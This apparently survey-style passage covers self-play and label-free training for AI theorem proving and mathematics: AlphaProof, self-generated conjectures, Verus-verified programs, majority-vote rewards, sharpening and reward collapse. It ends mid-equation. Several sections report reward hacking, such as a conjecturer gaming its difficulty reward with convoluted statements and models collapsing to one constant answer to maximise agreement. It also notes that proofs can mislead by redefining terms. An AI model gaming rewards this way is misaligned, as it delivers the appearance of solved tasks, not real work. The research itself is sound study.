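Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof in July 2024, and the paper by Hubert and colleagues followed in November 2025. AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's approach to Lean. A network with three billion weights takes what remains to be proved as input, suggests tactics and estimates how many steps are left. A search procedure then tries these tactics in Lean. If a tactic splits the goal into several parts, every part needs a proof, so the search scores the position by its longest branch and concentrates on the part that looks hardest.

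Chess always starts from the same position, but a prover needs many different statements. People had formalised far too few, so the researchers used Google's language model Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, with multiple versions of each problem. The translator got only 60% of a sample of 50 olympiad problems right on its first attempt. Mistranslated problems were still useful because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove them as written. The network learned from both proofs and disproofs, and a tenth of each training batch came from human-written proofs.

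The main training took about 80,000 TPU-days, where a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day. Translating the problems took another 100,000.

When search failed to solve a problem, AlphaProof trained further on variants of it. Gemini wrote hundreds of thousands of these, such as special cases, generalisations and possible lemmas, and the prover trained on them until it could prove the original or ran out of time. On past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, excluding geometry, AlphaProof solved 33.2% with two minutes of search per problem on one TPU and 43.7% with 12 hours. Training on variants raised this to 58.3% but used an average of 500 TPU-days per problem, a thousand times as much computation as the 12-hour search.

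At the 2024 olympiad, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini suggested hundreds of candidate answers and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof proved three of the five problems, including one that only five human contestants solved, with two to three days of practice for each. It solved neither combinatorics problem. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, bringing their combined score to 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Since then, language-model systems have reached the gold-medal level and helped with open research problems, as Chen and Li (2026) note in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*.

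AlphaProof wrote most of the proofs it learned from, but the problems in its main training came from people.

### Provers that write their own conjectures

In Dong and Ma's Self-play Theorem Prover, a language model acts as both a prover and a conjecturer, which writes new statements to prove. The conjecturer trains on the earlier conjectures that the prover could only just prove, so the problems get harder as the prover improves. The prover learns by expert iteration. After generating 51.3 billion tokens in Lean, the system had proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, a large collection of formal problems, compared with 13.1% for the best earlier result from expert iteration. The final model proved only 8 of 644 university competition problems, even with 3,200 attempts at each.

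*LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that the Self-play Theorem Prover's conjectures tend to cluster on a few topics and that its training can be unstable. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play for much longer than usual and found a related problem. Their conjecturer was rewarded for problems that the solver proved only occasionally, and it eventually learned to produce these by joining many clauses with "or" into long, convoluted statements. Lean accepted the proofs, but practising on them barely improved the solver's performance on other problems.

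Their remedy has two parts. The conjecturer sees an unsolved target theorem and has to write an easier statement related to it. A frozen copy of the model, called the Guide, then grades the statement on how relevant and how clean it is, with a rubric that the researchers refined after reading problems from a trial run. For a statement that the solver proves in a fraction *s* of its attempts, the conjecturer's reward is

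*r* = (1 − *s*) · *g*

where *g* is the Guide's grade. The reward is zero if the solver never succeeds or if the statement is among the easiest 30% in the batch.

The Guide is a judge and can be wrong. A bad grade might waste computation on a pointless exercise, but it can't put an invalid proof into the training data, because Lean still checks every proof.

Bailey and colleagues tested the method on 3,323 theorems, starting from a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with seven billion weights. After about 200 rounds it had solved more of them than the version with 671 billion weights did in four attempts at each. But the small model had practised on these theorems for millions of attempts, and the large one hadn't. Self-play's fitted long-run solve rate was 7% higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning on the same theorems, which is a fairer comparison. Most of the benefit seems to come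 from tying conjectures to unsolved targets. Without that and the Guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. Removing the Guide alone lowered the fitted limit only from 67.1% to 65.5%.

*CompassPlay* (2026) rewards a conjecture if training on its proof would move the solver's weights in the same direction as training on the proof of a known theorem. The conjecturer could see the known theorem, and by round 75, 96% of its usable conjectures were near-copies, many with only the names changed. When the reward also depended on novelty, the system used 40% fewer GPU-hours to solve as many targets as a system trained on difficulty alone had solved after 150 rounds. The researchers ran each method only once.

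Chen and Li worked out when a loop of this kind can keep improving. They treat theorems as points in a network and link two theorems if every prover of a given kind would do about equally well on both. The conjecturer moves from theorems the prover knows to linked ones, and the prover trains on those. If a large enough share of the links of every finite set of theorems lead outside the set, the number of theorems the prover can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds. A network that keeps branching like a tree meets this condition, but a flat grid doesn't, because only a small share of the links of a large patch lead outside it.

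Nobody knows how much of mathematics resembles the tree. The result also counts all theorems equally, so a system could achieve exponential growth by proving increasingly complicated sums. Chen and Li therefore propose a measure of diversity, which counts how many theorems lie within a few steps of something the prover can already do. A proof assistant can confirm that a theorem follows from the axioms but not that it was worth proving, and Hubert and colleagues describe mathematical taste as an open question.

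### Checked programs and tested programs

Much of the interest in self-play is in programming, where the usual verifier is a set of unit tests. Each test runs the program on one input and compares the output with the expected one. *Propose, Solve, Verify* gives the example of a program meant to recognise prime numbers, whose only test checks whether it accepts 3. A program that accepts only 3 would pass. The risk of passing a wrong program is greater if the model also writes the tests. *Learning to Solve and Verify* trains one model to write both programs and tests, and warns that naive versions of this approach accumulate errors.

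*Propose, Solve, Verify* avoids unit tests by having the model write programs in the language Rust and checking them with a tool called Verus. Each problem is a specification, which states which inputs are permitted and what must be true of the output. For example, a specification for finding the largest number in a list can permit any list that isn't empty and require the output to be at least as large as every item and equal to one of them. The solver writes the program and any hints Verus needs to prove it correct. If Verus accepts the program, the program meets the specification for every permitted input.

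The loop starts with specifications from human-written problems but never trains on human-written solutions. In each round, the solver makes ten attempts at every specification. The original model, which has three billion weights, then trains on one verified program for each specification solved so far. The proposer sees a dozen earlier specifications, labelled by how often the solver succeeded, and writes new ones at several levels of difficulty. The main experiment took about a day on one machine with eight GPUs.

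The researchers compared this with AlphaVerus, which prompts a model with 50 examples without training it, and with expert iteration on only the starting specifications. The table gives pass@1, the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct.

| Benchmark | Starting specifications | Prompting | Expert iteration | Self-play |
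|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny2Verus | Dafny2Verus | 24.1 | 34.5 | 65.6 |
| MBPP | MBPP | 6.5 | 3.8 | 36.8 |
| HumanEval | HumanEval | 7.2 | 5.6 | 19.1 |
| MBPP | Dafny2Verus | 6.5 | 11.0 | 25.3 |
| HumanEval | Dafny2Verus | 7.2 | 11.0 | 16.2 |

In the first three rows, self-play trained on the same specifications used for testing, but without their solutions. The last two rows are a better test of general skill, and the gains there are smaller. The paper's headline 9.6-fold improvement is over expert iteration on MBPP, which did worse than prompting alone when it had only 78 specifications to train on. When both methods started from Dafny2Verus instead, self-play did 2.3 times as well as expert iteration on MBPP.

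Increasing the number of generated questions per round from 4,000 to 32,000 raised pass@1 on Dafny2Verus from 59.5% to 74.3%. But when the loop used Dafny2Verus for practice and HumanEval for testing, the same increase made almost no difference, with 14.4% before and 14.3% after. More problems in one style may not help much with problems in another.

Spreading the questions over several rounds helped even more. A thousand questions in five rounds gave 42.3% on Dafny2Verus, compared with 28.0% for 4,000 questions in a single round. With five rounds, the proposer could adjust to what the solver had learned so far.

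To see how much Verus contributed, the researchers trained on all of the solver's programs, including those that failed its check. Pass@1 on Dafny2Verus fell from 65.6% to 31.8%, slightly below expert iteration without invented problems. On MBPP, with practice on Dafny2Verus, it fell from 25.3% to 11.3%, about level with expert iteration. So almost all the benefit of the invented problems depended on checking the answers. Removing the difficulty labels or using the same examples in every prompt did much less harm.

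### What a checker leaves open

A checker can only test the statement that someone wrote down. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. Someone thinking of school algebra might write that *a* − *b* + *b* = *a* for all natural numbers. That statement is false in Lean, but a proof that it is false would not show that the rule fails in school algebra.

Errors like this are common when models do the translating. AlphaProof's translator correctly translated 81.3% of the sampled olympiad problems in algebra but only 33.3% of those in combinatorics. Bailey and colleagues sampled 5,000 machine-translated problems and removed about a third of them, which the language model GPT-5 mini had classified as impossible to prove because of translation errors.

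Mistranslation matters less in training, where the prover can still practice on a wrong statement, than when someone wants to know whether a particular theorem is true. Formal methods help only partly. To improve AlphaProof's translator, the researchers had a version of the prover try to prove each new translation equivalent to a reference, but a person first had to write or approve the reference. Comparator can confirm that a proof is about the statement in a trusted file, but not that the file means what its author thinks it means. *Adversarial inputs* warns that a logically sound proof can still mislead its reader, for example by redefining a term deep in a library where no one will look.

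*A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) deals with a more ordinary version of the problem. Its language model edits a working file that contains both the theorem and the proof, so the model's instructions include restoring the original statement if it has changed.

Specifications for programs can go wrong in the same way. A specification for finding the largest number in a list might require the result to be at least as large as every item, but not to be in the list. A program that always returned the largest number the computer can store would then pass. *Propose, Solve, Verify* filters out badly formed specifications, but the filter can't detect whether a well-formed one describes a sensible task. Verus could also prove that a program follows a drug-dose formula exactly, even if the formula gives the wrong dose for patients.

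Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if a consistent list of axioms covers basic arithmetic and a computer could write the list out, some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from it. The continuum hypothesis, which concerns the sizes of infinite sets, is one such statement under the standard axioms of set theory. If AlphaProof tried to prove and then disprove such a statement, both attempts would run out of time, as they would on a problem that was merely too hard. People can add an axiom that settles the question. A checker can then verify what follows from the axiom, but not whether the axiom is a good one. Competition problems come with known solutions, so this limit hardly restricts training on them.

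Verus sometimes rejects a correct program, because no tool that analyses programs in a general-purpose language can accept all the correct ones and reject all the others. The solver can often fix this by adding hints. But a training method that penalises failures would still sometimes penalise correct programs, so *Propose, Solve, Verify* trains only on successes.

A lack of successes is usually the first limit a loop meets. *Designing Game of Theorems* (2019) imagines training a prover on 100 ordinary theorems together with Goldbach's conjecture, open since 1742, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The prover would improve until it could prove the 100 and then stop improving, because no small change would bring it noticeably closer to proving Goldbach. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a proof, eight attempts in each of 200 rounds give a total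 chance of 0.16%. The paper proposed giving provers credit for smaller statements proved along the way, which is roughly what the conjecturers of 2025 and 2026 supply. This raises the limit but doesn't remove it. The curve that Bailey and colleagues fitted to their best run levels off at 67.1%, so if the curve holds, about a third of their theorems would stay unproved however long the loop ran. Some of those may be mistranslations that GPT-5 mini missed.

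## Majority voting as a substitute for a checker

Lean can check a proof only after someone has stated the theorem in Lean, and most questions are never stated that way. But many questions have a short final answer, such as a number, and a model can train on these by using the majority vote among its own answers in place of a gold label or a checker. In several experiments, this worked about as well as training on gold labels for a few hundred updates, after which accuracy fell.

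### When a vote is right

Let *a*(*y*) be the final answer in response *y*, and let *m* be the most frequent final answer among all the sampled responses to the same question. The vote reward is

*r*(*y*) = 1 if *a*(*y*) = *m*, and 0 otherwise

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, put this reward into a simple loop:

1. The loop picks a batch of questions, usually 16.
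2. The current model answers each question 32 times.
3. A program extracts the final answers and finds the most frequent one for each question.
4. Responses that end in that answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
5. The training algorithm updates the weights just as it would with gold labels, and the updated model answers the next batch.

Reinforcement learning already samples many responses per question, so voting adds almost no computation. But a program must be able to match the answers. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, point out that voting needs one canonical answer to each question, which rules out open-ended writing. If a model wrote 32 essays, they would probably all differ, so each would get one vote.

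The case for trusting a vote goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who worked out in 1785 when a majority is more reliable than its members. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a model gives the right one 60% of the time, and it votes five times. The majority is right if at least three of the votes are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

If each vote is right only 40% of the time, the same sum gives a 32% chance that the majority is right. With 101 votes, that chance falls to about 2%, but if each vote is right 60% of the time, it rises to about 98%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general formula for this chance, which tends to 1 as the number of votes increases, provided each vote is right more than half the time.

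With human juries, the doubtful assumption is usually that people vote independently. Samples from a language model are independent once the question and the weights are fixed, but the chance of a right answer varies from question to question. A model that is right 60% of the time overall might get 60% of the questions right on every attempt and the rest wrong on every attempt, in which case voting would leave its accuracy at 60%.

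Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two ways a vote can go wrong. The sample may be unlucky, so that its majority differs from the answer the model really favours. In the two-answer case, if the model gives the right answer with probability *p* and votes *n* times, the chance of this is at most

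exp(−2*n*(*p* − ½)²)

which shrinks quickly as *n* grows. Or the model may favour the wrong answer, and then extra votes only make the wrong result more certain. The votes alone can't distinguish these cases, because a 60–40 split looks the same whichever side is right. The remedy that Wang, Wang and colleagues propose makes the training more cautious on close votes. It matched or beat the best existing method in 24 of 30 comparisons, but it can't do anything about confident mistakes.

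Despite its name, a majority vote only needs the right answer to be more common than any other. Most mathematical questions have far more than two possible answers, so the right one can win even when most attempts are wrong, as long as the mistakes differ from each other. Suppose a model is asked for the sum of the squares of the odd numbers below 12. It gives the correct answer, 286, in 30% of its attempts, and the other 70% are divided equally among seven different mistakes. In 64 attempts, 286 should get about 19 votes and each mistake about six, so 286 will nearly always win. But it is easy to forget the last square, which gives 165. If 40% of the attempts give that answer and 30% are still correct, 165 will usually win.

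### TTRL

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), trained models on benchmark questions, using the model's most common answer to each question in place of the benchmark's answer. For each question, they took the most common answer from 64 responses and used 32 of those responses to update the model. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that were right before and after training. AIME and AMC are American mathematics competitions, MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

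| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority-vote answers to MATH-500, it improved almost as much as when they trained it on the benchmark's actual answers. The gains in science were much smaller, possibly in part because wrong answers are more likely to match when there are only four options, and in part because practice doesn't teach a model scientific facts it lacks. The gains also shrank as the mathematics got harder. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, gained 45 points on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty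 levels and 17 points on the hardest.

On AIME 2024, the vote initially picked the right answer to only 37% of the problems. Zuo and colleagues explain the improvement partly by what they call a "lucky hit". When the vote picks a wrong answer, every response with a different wrong answer still correctly gets a reward of 0. The most frequent answer accounted for only 16.6% of the responses, and 92% of the rewards were right. But the model solved only about 13% of the problems per attempt, so giving every response a reward of 0 would have been right about 87% of the time without teaching the model anything.

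### Gains from random rewards

Some of the Qwen results are also weaker evidence for majority voting than they appear. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained with gold labels. Models from two other families, Llama and OLMo 2, improved little or got worse, and most of the Qwen gain disappeared on the newer AIME 2025. If random rewards can produce most of the improvement, an improvement after training on majority votes doesn't by itself show that the votes contained useful information.

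In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen had seen MATH-500 during pretraining. They gave models only the first 60% of each problem and had them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after Qwen2.5, neither model completed any problem word for word.

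Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with random numbers and operations to rule out memorization. Training on these problems with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while random rewards gave no reliable improvement and reversed rewards quickly made it worse. They also found that the model's starting score on MATH-500 depended heavily on the prompt format. Much of its apparent improvement in training only brought it up to the score it could already reach without the chat format.

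Contamination may not be the whole explanation. *Checking the Checkers* lists two others and leaves the question open. The first is that clipping, which limits how far a single update can change a token's probability, may strengthen the model's existing habits even when the reward is random. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is. The second is that strong models benefit more. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo 2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens, and the result depended sharply on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. That suggests the prompt can bring out useful behaviour, which random updates then sometimes reinforce.

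None of this fits the Llama results in TTRL very well. Llama-3.1-8B could complete hardly any of the MATH-500 problems from memory, and random rewards did little for its instruction-tuned version, but vote training raised that version's score by 15 points. The votes probably contributed to that gain, but it is hard to say how much they contributed to the gains of the older Qwen models.

### Sharpening

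Training on majority votes can improve a model by making it give its most common answer more often, without teaching it anything new about the question. Training often penalises the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour, which makes it possible to calculate the end result.

Let π₀(*y*) be the old probability of a response and π(*y*) the new one. Training tries to maximise the average, over responses drawn from the new model, of

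*r*(*y*) − β log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*))

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best π, define

*q*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the quantity above turns it into

β log *Z* − β log(π(*y*)/*q*(*y*))

The first term doesn't depend on π. The average of log(π/*q*) is zero if π and *q* are the same and positive otherwise, so the best choice is π = *q*. The new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(reward/β).

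With the vote reward, every response that ends in the favoured answer has its probability multiplied by exp(1/β) before the rescaling. Suppose β is 1 and the favoured answer starts at 60%. Its new probability is

0.6 × 2.718 / (0.6 × 2.718 + 0.4) ≈ 0.80

Repeating the calculation from there gives 92%, then 97%. The results are the same whether or not the answer is right. The penalty in real training is often much weaker than in this example. Shafayat and colleagues set its weight at 0.001, and exp(1/0.001), or exp(1,000), is so large that the optimum puts practically all the probability on the favoured answer. The penalty then does little except slow the model's shift toward that answer.

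He and colleagues prove that if the favourite stays the same from round to round, and each update makes it more likely, its probability converges to 1. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) has a similar result. If the favourite is wrong, the right answer may become too rare to appear in the samples even before that limit, and then voting can't bring it back. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes safeguards against this, which raised TTRL's average score from 57.6 to 59.7 in one set of runs.

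Sharpening can still be very useful. A model that gets a problem right in 30% of its attempts, with its wrong answers scattered, could end up getting it right every time. If sharpening were the only effect, accuracy on the training questions would rise to the accuracy of the starting model's majority vote and stay there. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, that would mean a rise from 12.9% to about 37%, most of the way to the 40.2% that TTRL reached. On MATH-500, sharpening alone would fall well short of TTRL's result. The starting model's vote was right on 66.4% of those problems, but after TTRL its single attempts were right 83.4% of the time, so the most common answer to some questions must have changed from wrong to right.

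He and colleagues also trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding confidence instead of using votes. The model's answer changed between right and wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

### Reward collapse

In longer runs, accuracy can fall below the level that sharpening alone would predict. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of problems and tested it on others. On two of the collections, training on majority votes worked as well as training on gold labels. On the third, DAPO, which has about 17,000 difficult problems, the two methods performed similarly at first. Accuracy with vote training then peaked after 400 to 600 updates and fell, while training on gold labels continued to improve the model. As accuracy fell, the vote reward suddenly jumped. The model had begun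 to write nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

This is reward collapse, and the vote reward almost inevitably allows such a solution, because a model that gives the same answer to every question always agrees with itself and so always earns the full reward. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 updates on science questions. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution of a given strength, the model works out the right amount, 68.4 grams, but then gives 0 as its final answer. It also answers 0 to a question about the maximum speed of a wheel.

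The collapse happens because the model uses the same weights for every question, so one change to them can make its repeated answers to each question agree. The sharpening theorem doesn't describe this, because it assumes that each question keeps its original most likely answer, and for the sugar question that answer was presumably never 0.

He and colleagues compared the vote with four rewards based on the model's confidence. Performance rose and then fell with all five, though the failures took different forms. Rewarding the total probability of a response led to very short responses, because every additional token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. Voting was among the slowest to deteriorate, but even with the most stable settings they could find, training collapsed after about 1,000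 updates. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports sharp declines in three Qwen models trained with voting. Its alternative, which compares the votes on a question with those on a rephrased version, stayed stable in the same tests.

Training on fewer questions prevented the collapse. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 updates on random subsets of DAPO, it remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They suggest that the model soon settles on one answer to each problem, so every advantage is zero and training stops. A large collection keeps supplying questions on which the model's answers still vary, so the pressure to find a shortcut continues. This would explain why TTRL, which trained on small benchmarks, mostly avoided collapse. R-Zero, which votes on problems it generates,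 declined in the long run.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They stopped training at the peak, which they located with gold labels for 1% of the problems. The peaks on different test sets nearly coincided.
- They took all the votes from the starting model and kept those labels fixed. Training was much more stable and reached a similar accuracy.
- They trained on only the easiest third of the problems, which delayed the collapse beyond the end of the run. Choosing the problems on which the model's votes agreed most worked for this, so it took no gold labels.

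Models differ greatly in how long they last before collapsing. He and colleagues define the collapse step as the update at which less than 1% of the rewards match those that gold labels would give. Across seven models, in a setting chosen to speed up collapse, this step ranged from 14 to 195. Models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training with gold labels, and measuring the collapse step took less than a fifth as many tokens as that training. They present the measure as a low-compute way to choose a starting model without gold labels, although their definition requires gold labels to tell when the step has been reached.

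### Why wrong votes can cancel out

The sharpening account describes one question at a time, but in practice each update combines many questions. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that combining questions makes wrong votes much less harmful than they seem.

An update changes billions of weights, each by some amount, so it has a direction as well as a size. The cosine between two updates is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Wilson and colleagues compared the update that gold labels would produce with the update from votes on the same responses, using five Qwen and Llama models.

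Most of what a model learns from a question is specific to that question, so two gold-label updates based on different questions agree only partly, with cosines from 0.37 to 0.84 depending on the model and the number of questions. The researchers therefore split the questions into halves and compared a vote update from one half with a gold-label update from the other. These agreed almost as well as two gold-label updates did. Corrected for the limited number of questions, the estimated cosine between the average vote update and the average gold-label update was between 0.997 and 1.013 for all five models (an estimate can exceed 1, the maximum for a true cosine).

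In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it, and the rest came from the other questions. In one batch, the majority vote was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update was still expected to improve the model's accuracy on 82% of those questions.

This works only if the errors don't all push the same way. If someone takes 100 steps of one metre in random directions, they typically end up about 10 metres from where they started, but 100 steps in one direction take them 100 metres. Suppose a batch has *B* questions, the vote is wrong on a share ε of them, and a wrong label does about as much to the update as a right one. Let *c* be the average alignment between the errors on different questions, and *g* the average alignment between the gold-label updates for different questions. The sideways push from the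 errors, relative to the size of the gold-label update, is then *R*, where

*R*² = ε × (1 + (ε*B* − 1)*c*) / (1 + (*B* − 1)*g*)

If ε is 0.5, *g* is 0.02 and the errors are unrelated, then *c* is 0, and *R* is 0.29 for a batch of 256 questions and 0.10 for a batch of 2,560. With the same ε and *g*, if the errors are as closely aligned as the gold-label updates, *R* never falls below 0.5 at any batch size. In Qwen3-4B-Base, Wilson and colleagues measured *g* at about 0.022 for questions where the majority answer was right. They measured the alignment of the vote errors at 0.0004 or less, about the same as for random rewards.

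They tested the idea by corrupting gold labels in two ways. In one, they reversed each reward at random with probability ε, so that a reward of *r* became, on average,

(1 − ε)*r* + ε(1 − *r*) = (1 − 2ε)*r* + ε

If rewards of 0 or 1 are flipped at random with probability ε, the expected reward is 1 − 2ε times the true reward, plus ε. The algorithm removes the constant ε when it subtracts the group's mean, so the average update keeps its direction and is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, which is 0.6 if a fifth of the rewards are wrong. In one experiment, a fifth of the rewards were reversed, either at random or by a rule that favoured short responses, flipping the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones. The estimated cosine with the true gold-label update was 1.01 for random flips and 0.29 for the length rule. With 31% of the rewards reversed, the length rule gave −0.13, so training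 would have pushed the model slightly in the wrong direction. An error rate is therefore of little use for judging a set of labels unless one also knows whether the errors have something in common.

Wilson and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same questions, once with votes and once with gold labels. The starting model's vote was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, none of which they deliberately used in training. After 20 updates with the vote reward, the model's vote was right on 13 of those 66 and wrong on 3 of the 68 it had originally got right. The vote added no outside information, but practice on some problems apparently improved the model's methods on others.

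Gold labels still worked better. Over all of MATH-500, vote training raised the accuracy of single attempts by 23.7 percentage points, about nine tenths of the 26.2-point gain from gold labels. But it raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote only from 74.7% to 77.2%, about a quarter of the gain from gold labels, which raised it to 84.5%. Doubling the batch to 512 questions didn't close this gap in a shorter test, and the researchers don't know what causes it.

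### Where the two accounts conflict

The two accounts agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Wilson and colleagues accept that majority voting with a fixed model returns the model's most common answer, right or wrong. Their formula also allows for reward collapse. Once a model starts to answer 0 to everything, its errors on all the questions are in the same direction, so they don't cancel at any batch size. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail for a similar reason when many questions involve the same widespread misconception.

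The errors showed slight signs of a common direction even in their own run. Over nine successive updates, the average cosine between the errors was 0.03, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.4 for gold labels. The errors also accumulated a little faster than unrelated ones would have. The whole run lasted only 26 updates, and He and colleagues found that votes match gold labels early on, while their collapses with ordinary settings mostly came much later. The cancellation of errors is therefore good evidence about the start of training but weak evidence about a loop intended to run for a long time.

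The accounts differ more seriously on whether vote training can correct a model whose most common answer is wrong. He and colleagues describe the training as amplifying what the model already prefers, but some of their own results are hard to reconcile with this. They chose 32 problems where the starting model's vote was nearly always wrong, and training on these still improved its scores on AIME 2024 and AMC. They also trained on a single problem whose highest-scoring response was usually wrong, and the model began to solve two unrelated problems. They repeated this with six different training problems. Each batch contained only one problem, so errors on different problems can't have cancelled out. He and colleagues suggest that the sharpening carried over to problems where the model's confidence was better justified.

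They also lead to different practical advice. Wilson and colleagues recommend a steady supply of fresh, varied questions, so that errors stay unrelated, and fresh votes from the current model. In their run, labels from the starting model were nearly as accurate as current ones but delivered only 63% of the gold-label update, while current labels delivered 98%. Shafayat and colleagues found that frozen labels made training more stable with little loss in performance. They and He and colleagues also found small, fixed sets of questions safer than large ones. Fresh questions and labels may well give better updates at the start but also give the model more chances to learn the shortcut later. Finding out when the second effect overtakes the first would take a run of a thousand updates or more, with the alignment of the errors measured throughout.

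## Models that judge their own answers

A proof written in ordinary English has no short answer to vote on, and Lean can't check it until someone translates it into Lean's formal language. The usual fallback is to have a language model judge the proof. In a closed loop, the judge is the same model that wrote the proof, given a different prompt.

Suppose a model is asked to prove that two odd numbers always add up to an even number. In one attempt, it writes the numbers as 2*a* + 1 and 2*b* + 1 and adds them to get 2(*a* + *b* + 1). In another, it notes that 3 + 5 = 8 and 7 + 9 = 16 and concludes that the rule always holds. To judge an attempt, the model receives the question, the attempt and an instruction to look for mistakes. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to score attempts. Software can read off the probability that the model gives to the word "Correct".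 The model can write out its reasons and then give a verdict or a mark out of ten. Or it can compare attempts two at a time in a knockout tournament. The model then trains on the attempts that score well.

When a model judges its own answers, the judge and the solver share the same weights, so it isn't obvious why the judging should help. It might help if spotting a flaw in a finished proof is easier than finding a proof. But a model that treats two examples as enough to establish a general rule when it writes a proof might make the same mistake when it judges one.

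### Measuring the gap

Song and colleagues measure the judge's advantage by how much accuracy rises when the judge filters the solver's answers. For a solver *f* and a judge *g*, the generation-verification gap is

gap(*f*, *g*) = accuracy of the answers from *f* that *g* accepts − accuracy of all answers from *f*

Suppose a model attempts a problem 100 times and gets it right 40 times. The judge accepts 30 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Of the 50 accepted answers, 60% are right, compared with 40% of all answers, so the gap is 20 percentage points. The relative gap is this gap divided by the 60 points of possible improvement, or one third.

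In general, let *p* be the share of answers that are right, *s* the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and *e* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

gap = *p*(1 − *p*)(*s* − *e*) / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*e*)

The gap is positive whenever *s* is larger than *e*, so a judge can make many mistakes and still be useful. The gap is zero if the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, however strict the judge is.

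Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, mostly on school and competition mathematics. The weakest models, including a seven-billion-weight version of Llama, solved some of the problems but had a gap of zero or less with nearly every way of judging. When the judge gave reasons before a mark, the relative gap rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computation used in pretraining, but the absolute gap showed no such trend.

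Models also judged each other's answers. A stronger judge produced a larger gap. With the same judge, a stronger solver produced a smaller gap because its mistakes were harder to spot.

A task that is easy to check in principle can still be too hard for a particular model to check. Checking a 4-by-4 sudoku only requires looking for repeated numbers in each row, column and block, yet the seven-billion-weight version of Qwen2 had a gap of about zero on these puzzles. The 72-billion-weight version solved 8.8% of them per attempt and had a gap of 17 points. On trivia questions the gap stayed below one point at every model size, presumably because a model that hasn't learned a fact can't check an answer against it.

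When the researchers repeated the cycle of judging and training on school mathematics, the gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds, about as fast for large models as for small ones. This matches the sceptical prediction from 2023. Even in the first round, some of the improvement came from learning to put the answer in the required format rather than from judging. This made two of the models more accurate than their own filtered answers.

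### A ceiling set by the judge

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, tried to predict where such a loop stops. Let *U*ₛ be the solver's uncertainty about its answers, and *U*ᵥ its uncertainty about the answers it keeps after judging several. Lower is better for both. Leaving out a constant that allows some gap to remain at the end, their equations are

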